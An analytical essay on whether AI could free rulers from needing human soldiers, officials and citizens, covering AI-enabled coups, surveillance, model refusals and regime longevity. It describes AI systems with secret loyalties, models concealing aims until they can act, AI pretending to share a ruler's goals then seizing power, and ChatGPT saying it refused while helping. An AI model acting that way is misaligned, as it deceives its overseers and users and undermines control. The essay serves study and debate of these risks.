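The most detailed version of this argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It described these capabilities as far beyond the AI of the time. AI is now much closer to doing the office work than to replacing the soldiers, because AI agents already complete long tasks on a computer, while no army could yet hold a city with robots alone. But a plotter would not have to automate the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only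 a few battalions, because the rest of the army did not intervene.

Forethought describes two ways machines could come to obey one person. In the first, a leader openly demands it. A head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so it sounds reasonable for military robots to follow his orders. But if their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, the robots may carry out an illegal order. Makers could easily leave this unsettled if they are rushed, for example because a rival country is about to deploy its own robots.

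Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might have its systems build the next generation to serve him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next until some of them run an army's drones. Researchers have built models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. But as of April 2025, such deception was basic and easy to detect, and inserting it took extensive technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Secret loyalties become more plausible if AI replaces those colleagues.

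AI might also help a coup without replacing any soldiers. Coups often succeed because they look certain to succeed, so opponents give up. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters who had hacked it could tell all those officers at once that everyone else supported the coup. If Hume was right that soldiers obey partly because they expect others to obey, this could persuade even officers who privately hated the plotters to go along.

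The step about timing is the least certain. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves think countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough. Governments could divide control of military AI among many officers, require several people to approve a major order, let a court veto it, and fit the machines with off-switches that don't depend on the AI's judgment. Most powerful people also have a selfish reason to agree to such rules, since a coup would probably put someone else in charge.

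### A state that needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary competition could make governments less dependent on people, even if nobody plans a coup. States want armies better than their rivals' and cheaper administration, and AI could provide both.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that human police and soldiers restrain a government. It can't treat them, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse particular orders, either as a whole force or individually. Automation weakens both restraints, and better surveillance could let the state break up a protest before it grew large enough to test the loyalty of police or soldiers.

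States also need their citizens' work and taxes. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to countries funded by oil, whose rulers need less from their people and often listen to them less. Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would protect people from poverty, but it might not solve this problem, because people would depend on the state for their living and the state would no longer need their taxes.

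Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, but it was already a democracy with strong courts and parties when it found oil. Its example suggests that a country with such institutions can keep them even when the government needs its taxpayers less. It is less reassuring for countries that don't yet have them. Norway's government also still needs human police officers, teachers and clerks, so Norway is only a partial test of the argument.

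Hadshar has since described, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, how a few people might gain control of a country that still holds elections. She imagines a future United States in which nobody has a job and voters choose whoever offers the best handouts. The parties use AI systems from large technology companies to help pick candidates, and the systems favour candidates who approve of those companies' actions. A small group settles foreign policy and investment out of public view. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her, wrote that the most important political question may become "whether elections continue to matter at all".

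The scenario depends on labour losing its value. Hadshar argues that everyone currently has some labour to withhold, and that nobody can confiscate it, though a ruler can lock up the person. Her forecast is about AI that can do most or all human work. She said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time of the interview.

Hadshar's imagined citizens resemble those under Tocqueville's elected guardian, except that the government now depends on voters only formally, because they choose between candidates somebody else has already approved. This outcome isn't inevitable even with very capable AI, since voters who noticed what was happening could found a new party. But Hadshar suggests they may not notice, because events move too fast or powerful people deliberately confuse them.

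### Finding the officials who would refuse

AI can weaken officials' tacit veto long before it replaces any of them. The veto depends on the ruler not knowing who is using it. The tsar could send an obstructive official to Siberia, but first he had to tell the obstructive from the merely slow. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they do or want. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems. Illiberal leaders can therefore identify and punish, on a large scale, officials they consider disloyal.

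Suppose an immigration officer dislikes a new rule and deliberately delays the files of certain families. Her supervisor, who oversees thirty officers, sees only that she is a little behind. A program with access to her case notes, her messages and the times she opened each file could detect that she is slow only with those families. It could run the same comparison for every officer in the country overnight. Once officers know this, most of those who delay files will probably stop, and nobody will have to be punished.

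A program that predicts which officials are disloyal would also flag some loyal ones. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a dilemma with any system that predicts who is a threat. If the ruler acts on weak evidence, he punishes innocent people and creates resentment, and if he waits for strong evidence, he misses real opponents. Suppose 2,000 people in a civil service of 100,000 quietly obstruct orders. A program that flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else would identify 1,800 obstructive officials and 4,900 loyal ones. A stricter setting might flag 1,000 obstructive officials and 490 loyal ones.

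A ruler who fired all 6,700 people on the longer list would lose many good officials and frighten the rest. He might accept that, since frightened officials don't obstruct much. But they also tend to do only what the rules require, and a government needs staff who use judgment when a rule doesn't fit.

The same tools have good uses. They can help an elected government find out which officials take bribes and when a police force ignores court orders. An official who secretly obstructs a law that voters chose is hard to defend on democratic grounds, even for someone who shares her views. Nagawa therefore argues that the rules protecting civil servants' autonomy need updating for an age of data. In a democracy, updated rules could protect an official who refuses openly or reports an abuse without protecting one who hides files, though in a dictatorship hiding files may be the only way to resist.

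This method requires the least new technology of all the ways AI could free rulers from their dependence on people. It needs only models that can read records many governments already keep, not robots or AI that surpasses human experts.

### Machines that might not obey

A ruler who replaces people with machines has to trust the machines instead. In Xenophon's *Hiero*, the tyrant fears his own guards, and La Boétie thought he had reason to. AI guards don't want money and have no families for the ruler to offend. But the ruler can't build them himself, and he can't be sure what they will do in a situation nobody has tested.

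A ruler's military machines might obey someone else. If the company that made them has given them a secret loyalty, or an enemy has hacked them, the ruler may not find out until they turn on him. Machines designed by one company may also share the same weaknesses, so a single attack could disable or capture most of them at once, whereas an enemy who wanted to bribe a human army would have to bribe a great many people.

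The AI systems might also have aims that nobody intended. Forethought considers the possibility that someone seizes power with AI systems that only pretend to share his goals, and that the systems later take power for themselves. He would struggle to prevent this, because he could not easily ask other people to help him control them.

Because machines are unreliable, a prudent ruler might automate slowly and keep people in the most sensitive posts, such as guarding him. This is weak reassurance for everyone else, since many rulers have been imprudent, and La Boétie's emperors kept hiring guards who might kill them. Even a failed attempt to replace people with machines could do terrible damage. Unreliable machines also don't offer the protection that human soldiers do, because soldiers are most likely to refuse when an order is cruel, while a faulty machine may fail at any moment for reasons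 unrelated to cruelty.

### Companies that refuse to supply AI

Rulers also need somebody to sell them the AI. In 2017 the US defence department began Project Maven with Google to recognise objects in drone images with AI. Google's employees protested, and its contract ended in 2019. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) notes that the programme continued without Google. It also cites reports that by February 2026 the Maven system, now built by Palantir, included a language model that searched and summarised intelligence reports.

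A larger dispute began early in 2026. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to supply its AI model Claude to the defence department under a contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement. Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with the technology, because AI can combine the data that the government buys without a warrant into a picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it did not intend to spy on Americans illegally, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

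On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, and it soon added more explicit wording after critics called the original too weak. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California suspended the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under a different law.

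Forethought had suggested in 2025 that contract terms could be a good safeguard, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. That remained true, but the government could punish the supplier and turn to a competitor. The dispute made the issue public and made OpenAI more likely to clarify its wording. A refusal by one company therefore seems to delay a determined government and expose what it wants, but not stop it.

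If a government makes the same request of five AI suppliers, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one will agree. The government can also avoid suppliers altogether by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers, where the model's developer can't see or stop what the model does.

### Models that refuse

A company can also try to reproduce the protection that human agents provide by training its models to refuse, as Anthropic has done. Its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the model should behave and why, says that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even at Anthropic's request, as a soldier might refuse to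 fire on peaceful protesters.

Claude must therefore judge what is legitimate. The constitution tells it to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, such as winning an election, or by fraud and force. It should also consider whether courts, voters or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the document forbids absolutely. But the constitution covers only the models Anthropic offers to the general public, and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. In 2025 the company had already released versions for national-security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material.

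A model's behavior can differ from what its company writes. Between March and May 2026, Hussain and Vincent tested the public version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trains under its own rules. They asked for help with tasks resembling those of real surveillance systems, such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals, writing monitoring software and censoring speech. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 requests in plain language. Sometimes it said it was refusing but helped anyway.

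Hussain and Vincent stress that their numbers describe only the requests they tested, which they chose to show what kinds of answers ChatGPT could produce. The model may therefore help with more or less than 60% of all requests for surveillance. Some of the requests could also have an innocent purpose, since a shopping centre may want several cameras that work together. Still, a model that often helps with such tasks when asked directly would do little to hinder a government, which has its own engineers and can make each request sound routine.

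Companies can also notice misuse after it happens. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China, but only after ChatGPT had helped their users debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities.

In a human conspiracy, one member may understand the whole plan and object, but an AI agent may be given only a small part of it. Compiling a list of addresses and planning a delivery route are ordinary tasks, and each can be requested without revealing that the addresses belong to dissidents. Forethought recommends that companies keep records of use and review them for patterns that only show up across conversations. But such a review is also a kind of surveillance, and somebody has to decide who may read the records.

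### Who decides what a model refuses

If models did refuse reliably, the people who wrote their rules would have more power than any soldier who refuses an order. A soldier can refuse only for himself, but a company that changes a model's rules changes the behaviour of every copy, so ten thousand AI clerks could all refuse an order or all carry it out. If they all refused, the government could not simply replace one with a willing copy, as it could replace Xu Qinxian in Beijing with a willing general. But using copies of one model would also mean losing the independent judgment of ten thousand people, who might each have noticed something different.

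No way of interpreting the rules avoids this concentration entirely. Forethought considers three ways to handle unclear cases. If the AI follows what the people who wrote its rules meant, they could have intentions that nobody else can find in the text. If it follows a committee's interpretation, the committee could use the AI to stage a coup. And if it interprets the text for itself, somebody may find a loophole. An AI that always deferred to its committee would obey even if the committee declared itself the government, whereas soldiers would ignore a supreme court that did the same.

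The defence department's complaint about Anthropic therefore raises a real concern, whatever the department's motives. Nobody elected the company, and a supplier that can refuse to help with mass surveillance could also refuse to help with an investigation into its own taxes. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, fears that AI will become a rival to the state as governments build it into their basic functions, and that neither democracies nor dictatorships will be able to hold it to account. Veitch cites a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the company's mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". A company in that position might be able to paralyse a government by withdrawing its services.

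Nobody elects soldiers to refuse orders either, yet few people regret that the commanders in Moscow did. Refusing can stop someone else from acting, but it doesn't let the person who refuses do whatever he likes. The danger grows when a company that can refuse orders can also give them, as it could if its systems were secretly loyal to its chief executive, or when it is the only supplier of something the government can't manage without.

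Having several suppliers reduces the second danger but makes it easier for a government to find one that will do what the others refuse. A law could avoid this trade-off for the most serious decisions by requiring models from several independent companies, as well as human officers, to approve an order before any machine acts on it. A single refusal would then stop the order. But a faulty or disloyal model could also block a legitimate order, such as one to defend the country against an attack, so the law would need a way to overrule a refusal in public, perhaps through a court.

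Rules for models could also be easier to inspect than a soldier's conscience. Anthropic publishes its constitution, so people can read and criticise it before Claude faces a difficult case. But Anthropic can revise the text whenever it likes, and outsiders cannot be sure that the model a government uses was trained on the published version. In Pettit's terms, people protected by such a model would still depend on its maker's goodwill, as the subjects of a kind master do.

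## Whether more data gives rulers true knowledge

A ruler can lose power because he is wrong about his own country, even if his police and machines all obey him. The fifth premise is that such errors would not stop a state that uses AI, because it would know far more than any earlier ruler. But much of the data such a state records comes from people who fear the government and officials who want to please it.

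### Why frightened people mislead their rulers

In late 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in another city. Tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square in 1968, but this time the crowd that party officials had gathered jeered. Film of the event shows his shock. He was dead within four days. In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) think he did not know how unpopular he was.

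The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) gives the example of Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him all their prizes for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

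Another economist, Timur Kuran, uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a political preference other than the one a person privately holds, which he defines as the position they would take in a secret ballot. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. In September 1977 the CIA judged that the Shah of Iran was very secure, and 16 months later he fled the country. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest.

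In Kuran's model, a person weighs the rewards of siding with the stronger party against the discomfort of hiding her real opinion. The more she dislikes the government, the fewer companions she needs before she will oppose it openly. Imagine ten people who all privately want the government gone. Two will protest if at least one other person does, and the other eight need two, three, four and so on, up to nine others. Nobody protests, so the government looks popular. Then the police insult one of the first two, and he protests alone. The other joins him, the person who needed two companions follows, and soon all ten are protesting.

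A program that read these people's private messages might have shown the ruler that they hated him. But it would also have had to predict how many companions each of them needed before joining. If the person who needed two others had needed three, the protest would have stopped at two people. They might not have known these numbers themselves, and surveillance can't collect a fact that nobody knows yet. *Now out of Never*, an article on the revolutions of 1989, argues that East Europeans misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed.

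Kuran chose his revolutions because they were surprises, so they can't show how often rulers misjudge their people. Ignorance also doesn't always bring a ruler down. In a model by Gehlbach and colleagues, crowds always cheer a popular ruler and sometimes cheer an unpopular one out of fear. If p is the initial chance that a ruler is popular, and q is the chance that a crowd cheers an unpopular one, the chance that a cheered ruler is popular is p / (p + (1 − p)q).

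Suppose there is a 40% chance that the public supports the ruler. In a mild regime, where opponents have a 10% chance of cheering anyway, cheering raises the chance of support to 87%. In a harsh regime, where opponents have a 90% chance of cheering, it raises the chance of support only to 43%, so the ruler learns almost nothing. But he already pays his police, and using them costs him little more. In the model, the most repressive rulers therefore send out the police whether or not there is a threat, and survive. A moderately repressive ruler is in more danger because he may gamble that the cheering is sincere, as Ceaușescu did. If AI makes policing cheaper, more rulers could stay in power without knowing whether the public supports them.

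### When officials falsify the figures

Rulers also depend on what their officials report. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI might turn the dictator's wish to concentrate all information in one place from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace reply in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could instead trap dictators in their own illusions. China built an internet system for reporting diseases after the SARS epidemic of 2003, but when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials punished the doctor who first reported it and kept announcing "no new cases" until important political meetings were over. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved poor villagers into city apartments to meet their targets, and the villagers later became poor again.

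A program trained on false figures would learn to predict more false figures. It can also make an existing error larger. If the police believe that one district is full of dissidents, they will arrest more people there, and the predictions of a model trained on those arrests will lead them to send more officers. Farrell and colleagues note that this happens in democracies too, but people there can protest or go to court. In a dictatorship, the program's output may reflect the officials' own prejudice, and nobody dares to point it out.

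AI could sometimes let rulers bypass local officials. A ministry that sees every household's payments and electricity use doesn't have to ask county officials how many residents are poor. This would help a ruler learn about things people can't easily hide. But local officials may still operate the new system. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian note that officials may suppress alerts when their superiors want stability and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance. Surveillance companies also have reasons to exaggerate how well their systems work.

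A ruler does not always want advisers who would correct him. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator for whom repression makes losing power more dangerous, so he values loyalty over competence and makes more mistakes. An AI adviser has no career to lose and might give him bad news that no minister would. But the company that built it risks losses by displeasing him, so it has a reason to make the AI flattering.

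### Training a censor on censored data

*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to measure political sensitivity (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). People who censor themselves don't write the kind of post that the AI needs to learn from, so it fails to recognise such posts when people suddenly write them in a crisis.

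Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, made the AI considerably more accurate. Censors therefore benefit from free speech in other countries. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that this benefit is limited because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that people on foreign platforms don't. He advises Chinese people abroad to write plainly so that censors can't learn the codes from them.

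Human censors still decide ambiguous cases, according to Law, but the system can act quickly once a target has been identified. In September 2025, microphones caught Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. One user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat reported that a joke he sent a colleague about the conversation never arrived.

Yang's experiment measured how well AI recognises forbidden posts, which is a narrower task than finding out what people think. His results may also apply less to newer language models. A censorship model trained on labelled Weibo posts has few examples of dissent to learn from, while a general model's training data includes dissent from many countries, and the model may infer from context what an unfamiliar pun means.

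But censorship can also affect general models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in six studies that government control of the media already influences the output of such models through their training data. A ruler who asks a model what people think of his policies may therefore get an answer that repeats claims from the newspapers he controls.

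Chinese companies also train their models to avoid politics. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) compared ten models and found that the Chinese ones were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They refused to help organise even peaceful rallies in support of the government, because the restrictions mainly target anything that might lead people to act together. They also refused some requests for criticism that didn't involve organising anyone.

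Earlier research on Chinese censorship found that the government often left such criticism online because complaints about a corrupt mayor are useful to his superiors. Liu and colleagues argue that a company has a different incentive, since it may be penalized for allowing too much but seldom for refusing too much. If people increasingly write their complaints with such models, fewer complaints may reach the government.

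The police would probably have less trouble with these refusals. Liu and colleagues found that models can tell criticism from organising even when they refuse both, and that the models that refused most were not the hardest to get around. A government could also retrain an open model to answer, but it would find it harder to correct for what people were too frightened to write.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

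A ruler who has good data and only wants to find the people organising against him faces what Anastasopoulos and Lian call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". As in the search for disloyal officials, he angers people by catching the innocent if he sets the threshold for suspicion low, and misses opponents if he sets it high.

The problem is worst when opponents are rare. In a country of 50 million adults with 5,000 secret organisers, one adult in 10,000 is an organiser. The table shows the results at three false-alarm rates for a detector that catches 95% of the organisers and misses the other 250.

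| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Organisers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,750 | About 500,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 4,750 | About 50,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 4,750 | About 5,000 | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one flagged person in 100 is an organiser. For about half of those flagged to be organisers, the false-alarm rate has to be roughly as low as the share of organisers in the population. A ruler needs a better detector to reach the bottom row, because raising the first detector's threshold alone would also catch fewer organisers.

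Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they conclude that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. The table shows that a much more accurate detector would change the result completely. Their better argument is that people adapt. Once the police look for certain words or journeys, organisers avoid them, and a model trained on last month's behaviour becomes less accurate.

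A second reading by a more capable AI could remove many false alarms. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people, and its mistakes were independent of the first AI's, only about 5,000 of the 500,000 innocent people would remain on the list, along with about 4,500 organisers. At the 2025 price of Claude Opus 4.5, reading everything one person says and writes in a year costs about $40, not counting transcription. Rereading everyone on the first list would therefore cost the state about $20 million.

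In practice the two models would often make the same mistakes. If a woman jokes about blowing up the tax office, both models may classify the joke as a real threat, and adding a third won't help if it learned from similar data. If the second model repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 250,000 innocent people would still be on the list.

Human officers could check the list too, though Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this to be slow. Spending half an hour on each person would occupy about 143 full-time officers for a year, or about 7,500 if the system produced a list of that length every week. The Stasi employed far more people than that in a much smaller country. A state willing to pay for these checks could handle that many alarms, but half an hour may not be enough for an officer to tell a careful organiser from an innocent person.

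The ruler would also have trouble measuring his detector's accuracy. He can't count the organisers he missed, and if his police force confessions from innocent people, false alarms will look like successes. He might believe he is in the bottom row of the table when he is in the top one.

Unusual beliefs and habits are often much more common than secret organising, which makes them easier to detect accurately. Suppose 10% of a country's 50 million adults privately held a forbidden belief, and a detector caught 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 4.75 million believers and 450,000 other people, so about 91% of those flagged would be believers. A large religious minority would therefore have little of the protection that conspirators get from being rare.

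### The end of zero-covid

The main case in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* is China's "zero-covid" policy, under which the government tried to stop all spread of the coronavirus. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public building or leave home. Some people received red codes by mistake and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

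Officials could also misuse the health codes. In 2022, people could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province, and some planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned these depositors' codes red. A national government that relied on the codes to track the disease would have received false data from its own officials.

In October 2022 a protester on a Beijing bridge hung banners attacking the country's "dictator". In November people in many cities demonstrated against the lockdowns. Some held blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. On 7 December the government announced its largest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while the police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

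Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash". They argue that a strict threshold produced so many mistakes and grievances that the government had to loosen it abruptly. They acknowledge that the policy was also straining the economy and the administration. The virus was also spreading more easily by then, so the government might have dropped the policy even without protests. And an error-free health code would not have helped people who were angry about the lockdowns themselves.

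The case supports the narrower claim that controls can provoke resistance when they disrupt the lives of much of the population. The political scientist Jennifer Pan made this point in an interview with Rory Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, and added that people may not object to surveillance if it reduces street crime and its mistakes affect only a few others. In the same interview, Margaret Roberts, who studies censorship, suggested that more accurate surveillance might cause less backlash. The Chinese government had to abandon a policy in 2022 but stayed in power.

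### Why mistakes can make people more alike

A regime may not mind punishing innocent people. Pan argues that Chinese officials accept many false alarms to miss as few threats as possible. People still have a reason to obey despite false alarms, as long as obeying is clearly safer. With the first detector, an organiser has a 95% chance of coming to police attention, and anyone else has a 1% chance. If the police arrested people at random, those chances would be equal, and fear of arrest would give nobody a reason to obey.

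False alarms, however, usually fall on people who resemble the target. A detector that looks for religious extremists will flag a harmless man who prays five times a day more often than one who never prays. To avoid being flagged, he can pray less or pray where nobody sees him. People who want to be safe will avoid anything that might look suspicious, and the less accurate the system is, the more they have to avoid. A poor detector may therefore suppress more individual variety than a good one.

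People may keep this distance even if nobody is watching, just as many East Germans with almost empty Stasi files were careful. Anastasopoulos and Lian call a government's pretence of seeing everything the "panopticon bluff", after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking at them. They think the bluff fails once people see the system make obvious mistakes. But a mistake that sends an innocent neighbour to prison may frighten people more than it reassures them, unless they also see someone defy the system and get away with it.

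Iran shows that accurate information may not be enough either. After the protests that began in 2022, its government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair. Cameras can easily detect uncovered hair, but many women continued to go out without covering theirs. The cameras also didn't prevent an uprising in January 2026, which the regime survived by killing possibly more than 30,000 people.

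The table shows how much true knowledge different aims require.

| What a ruler wants | What he has to know | How much AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| To foresee a revolt | What people privately think, and what they would do if others acted | Somewhat, but people hide their opinions and may not know what they would do |
| To find secret organisers | Who they are | A lot, if false alarms are very rare |
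| To reduce poverty or stop an epidemic | What is really happening | A lot, where people and officials can't easily falsify the data |
| To change what people believe | Whether they mean what they say | Little, if they are afraid to be honest |
| To enforce rules about dress, language or worship in public | Who is breaking them | A lot, but he still needs someone to punish them |
| To make people cautious about being different | Very little, if they believe that someone will notice | AI's reputation may be enough |

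A government's errors therefore protect people from some uses of power more than others. They may lead it to start a disastrous war or miss a coming revolt, but they do much less to stop it from making people dress, speak and worship alike.

The dictator's dilemma also depends on fear, so it should affect a mild government less than a brutal one. People who trust a benefits office may tell it a lot about themselves if they think this will help them. They may still lie when the truth would cost them money, but they have less reason to hide their opinions. Tocqueville's elected guardian could therefore learn more about its citizens than a dictator with the same computers.

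## How long such rule could last

Someone who can't overthrow a tyrant can still hope to outlive him or escape abroad. The fifth premise is that neither succession nor flight would stop a collective that uses AI. Political scientists have good data on succession, at least for governments since the Second World War.

### What happens when a dictator dies

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, argue that a dictator's death in office seldom leads to a change of regime. They looked at all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. A regime survives, by their definition, if the same group stays in power under the same basic rules. The table uses figures from their summary of the research, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

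| | Leader died in office | Leader left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |

An earlier article by the same two researchers, reprinted in Madan's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, gives the period as 1946 to 2014 and the survival rate as 92%.

Comparing the two columns is a little unfair, because a coup or revolt usually means the regime was already in trouble. Leaders who died in office had also ruled for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for the others, so they had more time to build a loyal organisation. But the first column is striking on its own. The people around a dead leader keep their privileges only if the regime survives, so they have a strong reason to agree on a successor. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution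 gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but the prime minister took over instead. Two months later the political system was still intact.

A dictator's death is more likely to end the regime if he has concentrated power in his own hands. About 22% of highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of dictatorships with a strong party or another institution to manage the succession.

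A long-serving leader's departure can help people even if the regime survives. After Stalin died, for example, the Soviet Union remained a one-party state but executed far fewer of its citizens. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) studied leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years and left office after the Cold War, through death, revolt or other means. A year later, the same regime was still in power in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and the country had become a democracy in 24%. But repression tended to ease over the next five years. This may partly be a return to normal, since such leaders usually become more repressive towards the end of their rule.

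### Why parties outlast juntas and strongmen

How long a regime lasts depends a lot on what kind of organisation runs it. In *Authoritarian Breakdown*, Geddes (2004) compared regimes that had lasted at least three years and ended by 2000. Military regimes survived for 8.5 years on average, personal dictatorships for 15, and single-party regimes for nearly 24, excluding those that foreign armies kept in power.

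She explains the difference by what the regime's own members want. Most officers care above all about keeping the army united. If they quarrel over who should govern, many would rather return to the barracks, where they can keep their rank and pay, than split the army. Party officials don't have that option. Each faction is better off with the party in power, even when that faction loses an argument about policy, so the party usually gives its rivals jobs instead of driving them out. A strongman's friends also have little choice but to stay with him, though the arrangement depends on his health and on his having enough money to share.

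*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) later covered 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median military or personal regime lasted only eight. Regimes lasted about twice as long as individual dictators, and more than half of those that fell were replaced by another autocracy. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) adds that party-led regimes last less long when one leader takes personal control. A leader who weakens his party to protect himself leaves it less able to outlive him.

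These findings support the premise that succession would not end collective rule. An organisation can replace its head, and most of its members want it to continue. But these regimes typically end soon enough for a young adult to outlive them. A few have lasted much longer. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948.

A regime can also survive by abandoning its aims. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, but within a few years of Mao's death in 1976 it was dismantling the collective farms he had created. Data on regimes would count this as continuity, even though peasants' lives changed greatly. Such data therefore show that regimes can outlast their rulers, but not that a ruler's plans for other people's lives can.

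### How AI could preserve a dead ruler's aims

Some writers think AI could make a regime and its aims last far longer. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* defines stable totalitarianism as a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. Such a regime would have to arise, dominate at least a large part of the world, and then remove everything that might end or change it.

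The economist Bryan Caplan made an earlier version of the argument in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008). In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he called succession the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts. New leaders may not believe in the system as firmly as its founders did, especially if they have seen how people live elsewhere. Alexander Yakovlev, who helped Mikhail Gorbachev loosen Soviet censorship in the 1980s, had studied at Columbia University in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Caplan argued that a regime could shut out foreign influence, but would then fall dangerously behind its rivals.

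Caplan concluded that the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the greatest political danger is movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind. North Korea is a partial counterexample, because its regime has survived two successions despite falling far behind South Korea. It has kept most of its people ignorant of the outside world. It has also had nuclear weapons and Chinese support to protect it, which many closed regimes would lack.

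*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how AI might solve the succession problem. A human successor has his own memories and ambitions, but an AI system is software, so its owners can copy it exactly. They could give it a ruler's aims and store copies in many places. Error correction, which compares copies to find and repair damaged data, would keep them identical. If the systems running the government began to drift from those aims, officials or other AI systems could consult the original version and correct them. The researchers think an institution maintained this way could pursue nearly any set of aims for millions of years, if nobody stronger interfered.

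*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* compares consulting a preserved ruler to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, and treating their answers as final. But in 1791, only a few years after defending the Constitution together, Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. Madison later signed a law creating one as president. A preserved ruler would face many questions he had never considered, and his answers might depend on the year in which he was preserved.

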